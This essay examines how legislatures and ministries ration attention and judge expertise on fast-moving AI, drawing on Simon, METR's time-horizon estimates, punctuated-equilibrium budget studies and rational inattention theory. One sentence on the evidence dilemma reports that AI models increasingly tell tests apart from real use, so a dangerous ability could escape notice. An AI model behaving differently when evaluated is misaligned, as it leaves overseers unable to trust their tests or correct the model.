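# How governments allocate limited attention and identify expertise on fast-moving AI

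## What attention and expertise mean in AI policy

Legislatures, ministries and other public institutions receive far more information about artificial intelligence (AI) than their officials can read, and most of those officials cannot check technical claims themselves. Junior employees are often the first to face this problem. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says people on Capitol Hill now tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no other direction to go on.

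An aide in that position has to decide what to look at. Two members of the House of Representatives have circulated a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most powerful AI models. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would make chatbots verify their users' ages. Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills within the year, and the aide has research papers and company reports to read as well. The aide also has to decide whom to believe. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers want, employs many people who understand chips, but as Hammond points out, the rules on chip sales also affect its revenue.

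Allocating attention and identifying expertise are separate problems. Someone with time to read every document on export controls might still not know which engineer was right. A doctorate in machine learning would help them judge the engineers, but it wouldn't ensure that they read the document that mattered.

### Terms

*Attention* here means the limited time and thought that an official or institution can give to a signal, a problem or a source. *Information* is anything that reaches the official and could change a belief or a decision, and it takes time to read whether or not it proves useful. *Expertise* is the ability, gained through training and practice, to judge claims in a technical field more reliably than an intelligent outsider can. Few officials will ever have it for AI. The training programmes that Transformer describes instead aim to give staff only enough technical literacy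 to know what to ask, which answers to doubt, and when a claim that sounds neutral reflects a political position.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of language systems. By November evaluators were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A law that names particular models, or sets a technical threshold based on them, can be out of date before it takes effect.

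What a policy body (any public institution that makes, prepares or enforces policy) needs to know depends on its job. For example, a legislature deciding whether companies should report how much of their AI research is now done by AI systems, or whether the law should require a minimum level of human involvement, needs a rough idea of what is happening and what could go wrong. A ministry drafting the measure needs to know what it would cost and what other countries are doing. A regulator needs to know what each developer measured and whether its report is true. The staff of a technical institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, need access to the models because their job is to work out how to measure AI's share of the work. An international panel needs an account of the research, including the points on which researchers disagree, that governments with different interests will all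 accept.

The burden on legislators also varies by country. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that civil servants in a parliamentary system develop much of the policy, while the US system leaves Congress to write the laws.

### Information consumes attention

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic account of the attention problem in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He began with a pair of rabbits, one male and one female, that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. As rabbits multiply, lettuce soon becomes scarce, and in general an abundance of one thing creates a shortage of whatever it consumes. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information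 creates a poverty of attention", and someone has to ration that attention.

Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. Similarly, if a hundred officials each spend an hour on a policy report, it takes up a hundred hours of government time. None of that time appears in the sender's budget, so senders have little reason to send fewer reports.

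Institutions tend to miss this because they treat information overload as a delivery problem. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) cites Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the staff could read the larger volume of messages.

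Simon drew a design rule from this. A new computer or organisational unit reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it produces less information than it takes over from them.

A unit can easily fail this test, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten officials in a ministry each spend five hours a week reading about AI, or fifty hours in total. The ministry sets up an AI team to do this reading for them and send out a weekly brief that takes an hour to read. If the ten officials give up their old reading, staff outside the team now spend ten hours a week instead of fifty. If they keep up the old reading to be safe, the total rises to sixty. It also rises to sixty if the ten officials stop but the team sends the brief to sixty people. Even if the brief is equally good in all three cases, the outcome depends on what people stop reading and how many people receive the brief.

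Caulfield also records the reservations of two scholars who spoke alongside Simon. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, thought Simon too keen on leanness. Deutsch described attention as a chain of operations in which a person has to recognise that something deserves notice, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. Much of that depends on memory, and if all the information passes through one filter, whatever is removed by mistake is lost to everybody. Deutsch therefore wanted some redundancy, with several people covering the same ground. That takes more attention, so his advice conflicts with Simon's rule, and following either one completely will harm an institution.

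The economist Martin Shubik observed that one can easily swindle unwary investors by giving them full financial details and footnotes that they do not understand. His point connects the problems of attention and expertise, because more disclosure helps readers who can evaluate it but can leave others easier to mislead than before.

Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of scarce attention, but Simon's version is enough to explain why AI is hard for governments to follow. The facts change quickly, there is more research than the usual filters can handle, and companies hold much of the best evidence.

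### The pace of change

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Fox explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take over a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that time, and find the task length at which the chance falls to one half.

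METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. If that trend held for the two years a bill might take to become law, the law would apply to models with time horizons about a hundred times as long as those of the models its drafters had studied.

An official who wants to use that number must decide whom to believe. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation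 and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The kind of task matters even more. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's new suite includes a few tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, though they rated the best model "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Faisal also cites the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind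 to estimate the horizon at an 80% success rate on real workplace tasks. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about five hours for Google and eleven for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

A committee could hear one witness say that AI's abilities grow tenfold a year and another say that AI can be trusted with nine minutes of work. Both could be honestly describing the same models, using different tasks and different standards of success. Those differences are what a listener without technical training is least likely to ask about.

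### The growth of research papers

Many AI researchers post their work on arXiv, a free online repository where papers appear before peer review. Monthly submissions across all subjects doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Skimming that month's submissions at ten minutes a paper would take nearly forty people working full time for a month. Only some of these papers concern AI, but that share is growing fastest, and submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

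AI is part of the cause. Boboris explains that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, and arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that limit. AI tools have raised the limit, but the moderators have no more hours than before. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, a rule Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

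The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi objects to the principle of tying the amount of science that enters the record to the time volunteer moderators have, however much science is being done. That is a fair description of the policy, and Simon would probably have recognised it. When attention is the scarce resource, it sets the limit, and an institution can only choose between rationing openly and letting delays limit what gets through. The cap offers officials little relief, since they could not read even twenty thousand papers a month, let alone forty thousand. They are more likely to notice worse filtering, because policy staff depend on researchers to sort good papers from bad, and the researchers are now short of time too.

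### Knowledge inside companies

Some of the most useful evidence about frontier AI is never made public. Developers therefore know facts that governments need and lack, which economists call an information asymmetry. The asymmetry extends to expertise. Transformer notes that many of the people who understand AI best already work for companies with a stake in the rules, at salaries Congress could not match, and that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap in expertise.

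METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR's evaluators unusually close access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

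A government reader therefore gets the conclusion and a description of what is missing, but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is far better than a company's unsupported word, because METR is a separate organisation and kept the right to say where redactions mattered. Even full disclosure would not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

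### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to serious damage.

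Part of the delay would occur with any product, because nobody can study its effects before people use it. AI adds other difficulties. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

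The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Solid evidence now shows that AI-generated media cause harm and that AI contributes to cybersecurity problems, so governments cannot blame a lack of data for delaying action on them. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Biological weapons fall in between. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof. That was tolerable because a company can loosen a safeguard later if the worry turns out to be unfounded. A statute is harder to reverse, so the case for acting on weak evidence depends a good deal on how easily a government could undo the measure.

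Waiting for clearer evidence can seem prudent and still be a mistake. In the same 1971 discussion, Deutsch favoured slowing down where information was inconclusive. By Caulfield's account, he gave the example that overpopulation deserved more urgency than climate change because climate science was still unclear. This was reasonable on the evidence then available, but it proved to be poor advice.

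Even a careful summary of the evidence on AI goes out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, the length of tasks agents could complete had reached several working days, measured by METR's more lenient standard of success half the time.

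## How limited attention produces long neglect and sudden action

Political scientists who study policy change find that policies tend to stay almost the same for years and then change a great deal at once, and that governments seldom adjust policy on any subject gradually as new findings arrive. Gradual adjustment would be ideal for AI policy.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, give the example of Social Security, the US public pension programme. In 1940 it covered only 6% of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged Congress to expand it, advisory commissions recommended reform, and legislators introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two minor adjustments during the decade. Then in 1950, when the reasons for expanding the programme were much the same as they had been for years, Congress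 raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people. Spending grew by 3% in the fiscal year before the reform and by 25% and 37% in the next two.

One theory treats long neglect followed by sudden action as a systematic error in how people and institutions handle information. Another, from economics, shows that neglecting most subjects most of the time can be the best use of limited attention.

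### From many indicators to one

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the first theory. They use the term *disproportionate information processing* for responding too little to some signals and too much to others, compared with what all the available evidence would justify.

Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), start from an ideal decision-maker who has several indicators of a problem, none of them fully reliable. This person weights each indicator by its relevance and reliability and adds them up into an index:

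L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ + e

L is the index, each I is an indicator, each w is its weight, and e is a random error. The decision-maker changes policy in proportion to L. Suppose a ministry tracks AI through safety test results, reported incidents, job losses, investment and public complaints, and weights them equally. If reported incidents jump while the other four indicators hardly change, the index rises modestly and so does the ministry's response.

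In this theory, real officials rely on one indicator as a rule of thumb, such as a party leader's position or a phrase like "health care is a right". They don't monitor the rest of the evidence, which does no harm until some of it starts to matter. Then every decision is slightly wrong, and the errors add up because nobody is looking at the facts that would correct them. Eventually the errors become impossible to ignore, and officials rush to take in what they missed and often overcorrect. Jones and Baumgartner cite the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters showed the photographs.

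A problem that grows steadily can therefore produce a sudden change in policy. If the indicators an official ignores would justify raising a safety budget by 2% every year, then after ten years without a change the budget needs to rise by about 22%. That rise will look to an outsider like a response to a dramatic event, although the problem grew at the same pace throughout.

### Kurtosis and the simulations

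Nobody can observe the weights an official applies, so Jones and Baumgartner look for their effects in the pattern of policy changes. Their main tool is kurtosis, a number that is high when a series combines many tiny changes with a few enormous ones. To calculate it, one raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, averages the results, and divides by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes rare, large changes count heavily.

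If a budget rises by 1% in half the years of a century and falls by 1% in the other half, its annual changes have a kurtosis of 1. If it instead stays fixed for 98 years, rises by 7% once and falls by 7% once, the variance is almost the same but the kurtosis is 50. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with higher kurtosis generally have a tall central peak, few moderate changes and heavy tails.

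The ideal decision-maker's choices should be close to normally distributed because of the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, even if the quantities themselves are not normal, as long as a few of them do not dominate. Jones and Baumgartner illustrated this by drawing 10,000 random values for each of five indicators and transforming each indicator so that none was normal. Some, for instance, stayed nearly flat until a problem became severe. When all five had equal weight, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94. When one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

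The first result is solid, but the second needs more caution. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that they have no theorem proving that reliance on one indicator leads to heavy tails, and much depends on which indicator it is. An official who fixated on one with normally distributed changes would make roughly normally distributed decisions. If the indicator is jumpy, weighting it heavily carries its jumps into the decisions, where an average would have smoothed them out. The size of the effect is also doubtful. The favoured indicator was a cubed random number, and in another of their simulations a cubed number drawn from a uniform distribution had a kurtosis of only 3.70 by itself. Mixing in small amounts of four other independent indicators should barely change that, so 5.65 is higher than the set-up would suggest.

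### Institutional friction

An official who does notice a problem can rarely act alone. *Institutional friction* is the cost of reaching and carrying out a decision, which a signal must overcome before policy changes. Jones and Baumgartner distinguish the costs of bargaining towards an agreement from those of carrying it out, and add the cost of searching for information. They also count a cognitive cost, which arises when people do not realise that they have a decision to make. In the simplest version,

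R = bS − C

where R is the response, S is the strength of the signal, b is how strongly the institution would respond if acting were free, and C is the cost. The response is zero until bS exceeds C. If b is 1 and C is 3, signals of 2, 4 and 10 produce responses of 0, 1 and 7. The weakest signal has no effect at all, while the strongest keeps 70% of its force.

Jones and Baumgartner consider a fixed cost unrealistic, because in politics opponents choose when to impose it. Opponents may let a trivial change pass but will mobilise against a major one, although a campaign that is visibly winning also attracts supporters who push it further than the original signal warranted. Jones and Baumgartner therefore prefer a curve that dampens weak signals and amplifies strong ones, and in their simulations they cube the signal. A signal of 0.5 then yields a response of 0.125, and a signal of 2 yields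 8. Normally distributed signals passed through this curve once, to represent cognitive costs, had a kurtosis of 36. A second pass, to represent institutional costs, raised it to 977. They acknowledge that the choice of a cube is arbitrary, and the exact values depend on it. A square-root curve, which would suit officials who react at once and then lose interest, gave a kurtosis of 2.50, slightly below that of a normal distribution.

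In a further simulation, programmed by the political scientist James Stimson, the institution responds fully to signals above a threshold and partially or not at all to those below it. Whatever it leaves unanswered is added to the next period's signal, unless a signal in the opposite direction offsets it. Over a million periods, heavy tails appeared whenever friction was appreciable and disappeared without it. The distribution of real US budget changes had an even taller peak and heavier tails than the simulated one. The researchers attribute the difference partly to bandwagons, which the simulation left out.

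Friction does more damage when the subject changes quickly. Suppose a legislature starts work on a problem once the gap between the law and the facts reaches 3 units, and then needs two years to pass a bill. If the gap grows by 1 unit a year, it will be 5 units wide when the bill passes. If it grows by 3 units a year, the legislature will start two years earlier, but the gap will be 9 units wide when the bill passes and will require a much larger correction.

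### Evidence from budgets

Budgets are useful for testing the theory because governments record them every year in the same units. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), by Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, is the most extensive comparison. It covers 32 series on elections, news coverage, parliamentary activity, laws and spending in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. "Punctuated equilibrium" is their name for long stability broken by bursts of change. They mainly rely on L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less distorted by single extreme values and equals about 0.123 for a normal distribution.

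None of the 32 series was normally distributed, and budgets had the heaviest tails. L-kurtosis was 0.48 for US budget authority across 62 spending categories, 0.49 for Danish appropriations and 0.64 for Belgian budgets. The paper also summarises work on other countries, including a study of French government spending since 1820 that found the same shape even after excluding wars and foreign occupation.

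Baumgartner and colleagues also argue that tails grow heavier at each stage, from inputs such as elections and news, through bills and laws, to budgets, because each stage adds friction. Their data support this for budgets, but less clearly for the earlier stages. In the United States, the four input series and the seven policy-process series both have an average L-kurtosis of about 0.26. Laws have a lower L-kurtosis (0.25) than House committee hearings (0.33), although passing a law is far harder than holding a hearing. Ordinary kurtosis does follow the expected order, but the researchers consider that measure less reliable. The Belgian series follow the order more closely, but they cover only ten annual changes.

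Most of the evidence is against the simpler explanation that changes of government cause sudden shifts. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) examined 3,581 annual changes in US spending categories between 1947 and 2009 and labelled the top and bottom 5% as extreme. Extreme changes made up 10.12% of the changes in a new president's first budget and 10.04% of those in later budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues report that in Britain, only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities listed in the Queen's speech came in a new government's first year.

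### Rational inattention

Economists also start from the scarcity of attention that Simon described, but they assume that people use their limited attention as well as possible. In the theory of *rational inattention*, people choose what to learn under a fixed limit on how much information they can process. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) introduced the theory by treating a person as a communication channel of finite capacity. Economists usually measure that capacity in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that one fair coin toss resolves.

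A small example shows how the theory works. An official needs to estimate two independent quantities, say the cost of a hospital programme and the rate at which AI abilities will improve, both expressed in comparable units. The official's uncertainty about each follows a normal distribution, with a variance of 4 for the hospital programme and 1 for AI. Errors about either do equal harm, so the aim is to make the sum of the remaining variances as small as possible. If the official spends k bits of attention on a quantity, its variance falls to

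remaining variance = prior variance × 2⁻²ᵏ

and one bit therefore removes three quarters of it. The table compares some ways of dividing the official's attention.

| Prior variances (hospitals, AI) | Bits available | Bits on hospitals, on AI | Remaining variances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | **1 and 0** | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 | 4.25 |
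| 4 and 1 | 2 | **1.5 and 0.5** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 16 | 1 | **0 and 1** | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| 4 and 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 16 | 17 |

With one bit, the best choice (in bold) is to use all of it on hospitals and learn nothing about AI. Each small amount of attention removes a fixed share of the remaining variance, so it reduces variance most where the most remains. The first bit brings hospitals down from 4 to 1, level with AI, after which the official should divide any further attention equally. The official should therefore split a second bit in half, for totals of 1.5 bits on hospitals and 0.5 on AI. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, derives the general rule, which also allows some errors to matter more than others. Under that rule, doubling a quantity's variance while halving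 the harm per squared error leaves its priority unchanged.

Now suppose that AI becomes much less predictable, and the variance of the AI estimate rises to 16. With one bit of attention available, the official should move all of it from hospitals to AI, even though nothing about the hospital programme has changed. A sensible person can therefore go from ignoring AI to thinking about nothing else without panic or error.

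This has two consequences for a fast-changing subject. The first is that attention to AI leaves less for other subjects. In the example, the uncertainty left about hospitals rises from 1 to 4. Fulton shows that this depends on the kind of limit the decision-maker faces. If capacity is fixed, as it is for a minister with only so many hours in a week, more attention to one quantity means less for others. If people can buy extra capacity at a constant cost, as a ministry can to some extent by hiring analysts, attention to AI can grow without taking any from hospitals.

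The official must also know that AI has become less predictable. An official who still believes the variance is 1 will keep studying hospitals and expect a total of 2, when the true figure is 17. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) note in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, that wrong prior beliefs do extra harm in this theory because they also misdirect attention. They expect the theory to fit repeated decisions best, such as those of a hiring manager who reads hundreds of CVs and has learned where to look, and to fit new, one-off decisions less well. A good deal of AI policy consists of new, one-off decisions.

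Officials may have reason to pay little attention to a highly uncertain subject if studying it would tell them little. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) models attention as proportional to a subject's uncertainty divided by the noise in the available signals. If AI had an uncertainty of 16 and noise of 8, and hospitals had an uncertainty of 4 and noise of 1, the ratios would be 2 and 4, and AI would get only a third of the attention. This result is close to the model's premise that attention is worth more where the ratio is high, but the difficulty it describes is real. Estimates of how long AI can work unaided differ more than thirtyfold depending on the tasks and the standard of success, and a busy official could reasonably decide to wait for clearer evidence. Better measurement would then draw attention to AI even if AI had not changed.

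Real subjects are also rarely independent. News about AI chips, for example, bears on trade, energy and defence. In *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, Miao, Wu and Young (2022) show how to solve problems with several quantities that change over time. Fulton explains that in such cases it is often best to follow particular combinations of quantities instead of each one separately. The rationally inattentive official therefore builds something like Jones and Baumgartner's index, with weights that reflect what matters for the decision.

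### Systematic error or optimal neglect

Jones and Baumgartner's theory and rational inattention both predict that officials will ignore most subjects and sometimes switch abruptly, and both use friction to help explain this. Sims shows that a limit on information processing can have much the same effect as a cost of adjusting one's actions. The theories differ on whether the neglect is a mistake. Jones and Baumgartner argue that officials keep trusting information long after it has stopped being useful, and correct themselves only when forced to. In rational inattention, people ignore a subject because they have judged, correctly given their beliefs, that studying it is not worth the effort.

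Timing could in principle distinguish these two explanations. A rationally inattentive government should turn its attention to AI when AI becomes more uncertain or more important, which may be well before anything goes wrong. A government that keeps relying on an old indicator should turn to AI late, after errors have accumulated, and then overreact. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a government with outdated beliefs about how fast AI is changing would also be late, even if it used its attention perfectly given those beliefs.

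The two theories differ more clearly in their remedies. If the problem is fixation, officials need a wider set of indicators and a routine that makes them look at all of them. If officials are already using their attention well, more indicators only add to their load, and it would help more to make information easier to absorb or to correct their sense of how quickly the subject changes. I expect a short, regular report on how much the main AI measures have moved to be useful under either theory, since it interrupts a fixation, updates beliefs about volatility and takes little time to read.

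### What heavy tails can prove

Jones and Baumgartner write that if policy changes have heavy tails, one can conclude that disproportionate information processing is taking place. This inference requires changes in the severity of the problems reaching government to be roughly normally distributed, which researchers have mostly assumed rather than measured. They defend the assumption with the central limit theorem. A national government faces thousands of largely unrelated problems, so changes in their combined severity should be approximately normal.

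High kurtosis can also result from pooling programmes that differ in volatility, which researchers do to get enough data. Suppose annual changes are normally distributed in every programme, with a standard deviation of 2% in half of a government's programmes and 10% in the other half. Every programme is responding in the proportionate way that the theory associates with ideal decisions, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.6, almost exactly the figure from the simulation in which one indicator dominated.

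Baumgartner, who helped to develop the theory, and Epp found that programmes do differ in this way. Disaster relief had 26 extreme changes between 1947 and 2009, and Social Security had none. Hurricane damage fluctuates from year to year, while the number of older Americans changes smoothly, so a government that responded in proportion to both would still produce this contrast. They also found heavy tails in government revenue and public opinion. Extreme changes in spending followed 34% of the most dramatic shifts in one measure of the public's policy mood, compared with 17% of ordinary shifts. They conclude that even a government without friction would sometimes change its spending abruptly if it responded to disasters, revenue and public opinion.

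These inputs do not settle the matter either, because scarce attention may already have shaped them. Legislatures put off changing tax rates much as they put off other decisions. News coverage shifts abruptly between topics, and public opinion follows. The relationship with revenue is also fairly weak. American states with heavier-tailed revenue tended to have heavier-tailed spending, but a statistical model that included revenue and several other factors explained less than a tenth of the differences between states.

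Baumgartner and colleagues make a better argument, which does not assume that inputs are normally distributed. They say that all the institutions in one country face the same society, so differences between them must come from the institutions. But institutions respond to different parts of that society. Farm payments follow crop prices and disaster relief follows storms, often by formula, whereas a newspaper or a committee can choose its topics freely. The heavier tails of budget changes could therefore partly reflect what budgets respond to.

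Rational inattention can also produce abrupt behaviour. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe sellers who could charge any price but find it best to alternate between two. In *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), the best use of limited attention leads to partly random choices. Heavy tails can therefore occur even when neglect is optimal. A normal kurtosis would not prove that a government was using information well either, since the simulated officials who reacted quickly and then lost interest produced a kurtosis of 2.50.

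The budget studies establish that governments in several countries change policy too unevenly for it to be described well as a series of small, regular adjustments. They are much weaker evidence about why. Researchers would learn more by recording which indicators officials follow and comparing them with the resulting decisions. Baumgartner and Epp knew of no such studies and considered their absence probably the most significant gap in the field.

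### The paradox of search

Governments also decide how hard to look for problems. In *The Politics of Information*, Baumgartner and Jones (2012) describe a "paradox of search". A government that searches for problems finds them, and once it admits a problem exists, it attracts blame if it does nothing. Searching therefore leads to new programmes, sometimes more than the problems justify, and then to a political reaction against both the programmes and the searching. A government that does not search avoids all this, but the problems it misses can grow into crises that cost more to deal with.

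Baumgartner and Jones illustrate the second half with US mortgage lending. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the central bank, the power to regulate predatory loans. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, decided against a system for monitoring subprime lenders, which lend to people with weak credit. He said the effort would have been huge and that "it is not clear to me we would have found anything worthwhile". They do not claim that monitoring would have prevented the financial crisis that followed. Greenspan had weighed the likely value of monitoring against the effort required, as a rationally inattentive person would, but his estimate of that value came from beliefs that only monitoring could have tested.

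The same dynamic makes lists of AI risks hard to interpret. If a government sets up a unit to look for dangerous abilities, it will know of more dangers the following year, whether or not AI has become more dangerous. Without such a unit, it may have a short list and conclude that it does not need one.

How a government organises its search also affects what it finds. In specialised search, which Baumgartner and Jones call "expert" search, a small group with a clear mission examines a known problem and works out a solution. In diverse or "entropic" search, many people with different backgrounds and overlapping responsibilities look for problems that nobody has defined yet. Baumgartner and Jones measure diversity with Shannon's entropy, which economists also use to measure attention. The entropy is zero if one committee holds all the hearings on a subject, and 2 bits if four committees hold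 a quarter each.

*Agenda Setting and the Politics of Information* (Gupta, 2016) summarises the argument that both kinds of search have drawbacks. Specialists simplify and may leave out important facts, while diverse search uncovers so many problems that government grows larger and harder to manage. By Baumgartner and Jones's measures, the US government searched more and more widely from the late 1950s until 1978, and Congress legislated on a growing range of subjects. Both then declined, although the agencies and programmes remained. Gupta asks what caused the rise and fall, and whether other countries went through anything similar. Without an answer, it is difficult to tell how far the searching led to new laws, rather than a desire for new laws leading to the searching.

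Baumgartner and Jones favour diverse search for complex problems and reserve specialised search for problems people already understand, such as providing clean water. Eric Patashnik, writing in the same symposium as Gupta, doubts that the two kinds of problem are so easy to tell apart. Climate change looks complex, yet many experts would say that a carbon tax is a well-understood solution, and calling a problem complex can be a political move. Patashnik adds that specialists help detect and rank problems too.

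AI contains problems of both kinds. Specialists with access to a model need to test whether it helps people break into computer systems. Teachers, doctors and the committees that hear from them are more likely to notice that chatbots are changing how pupils learn, or how lonely people spend their evenings. A government that gives the whole subject to one technical institute will get good answers about the first kind of problem but may hear late about the second. Also involving several committees reduces that risk, though it takes their members' time from other work.

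## Who supplies governments with information about AI

People outside government gather much of the information governments receive about AI. Developers, academics, think tanks and campaign groups test models, write up the results and bring them to officials at their own expense. An office with two hours a week for AI can hardly refuse this help, but the information it gets depends on what the suppliers hope to gain.

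### How a claim reaches an official

A technical claim often passes through several people before a lawmaker repeats it, and it can lose its caveats on the way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that senators often repeated witnesses' hopes as if they were established facts. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the company's tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave the same two examples without the caveat.

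Large developers can take their claims directly to officials. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department to discuss subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Think tanks develop policy positions from research and provide witnesses to defend them. Campaign groups with less access can publish a striking number and hope that officials see it in the news.

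Academics sometimes convey other people's claims to governments. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied AI laws that US states passed between 2019 and 2022 and found that the people promoting them enlisted academics, whom both parties considered credible. Legislators then hear honest opinions from professors chosen by people with a stake in the bill.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

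Neither persuasion nor vote buying explains much lobbying. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Legislators also give time to public interest groups that have no money to donate and few members to mobilise.

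Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a *legislative subsidy*, meaning research, drafting and other work that lobbyists give to legislators who already share their aims. Influencing policy takes work, and legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle. A lobbyist specialises in one or two issues and can offer analysis, a draft amendment, a speech or a count of likely votes. This help lets legislators do more to advance the aims they already have, without changing their opinions.

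Suppose a legislator's staff work 20 hours a week, 8 on AI and 12 on housing, and a lobbyist does five hours of the AI work for them. If the office still divides its work in the same proportions, the total rises to 25 hours, with 10 on AI and 15 on housing, so housing gains three of the five extra hours. The lobbyist does better by offering an hour of help for every hour the staff spend on AI. If the staff respond by moving two hours from housing to AI, AI gets 20 hours of work and housing drops to 10.

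Hall and Deardorff think that matching is closer to real lobbying, because an idea for an amendment is useless until somebody in the office works on it. How much the office neglects housing depends on how willing the legislator is to trade one issue for the other. Lobbying can therefore redirect a legislator's attention without changing any opinions, and issues that nobody subsidises may get less attention.

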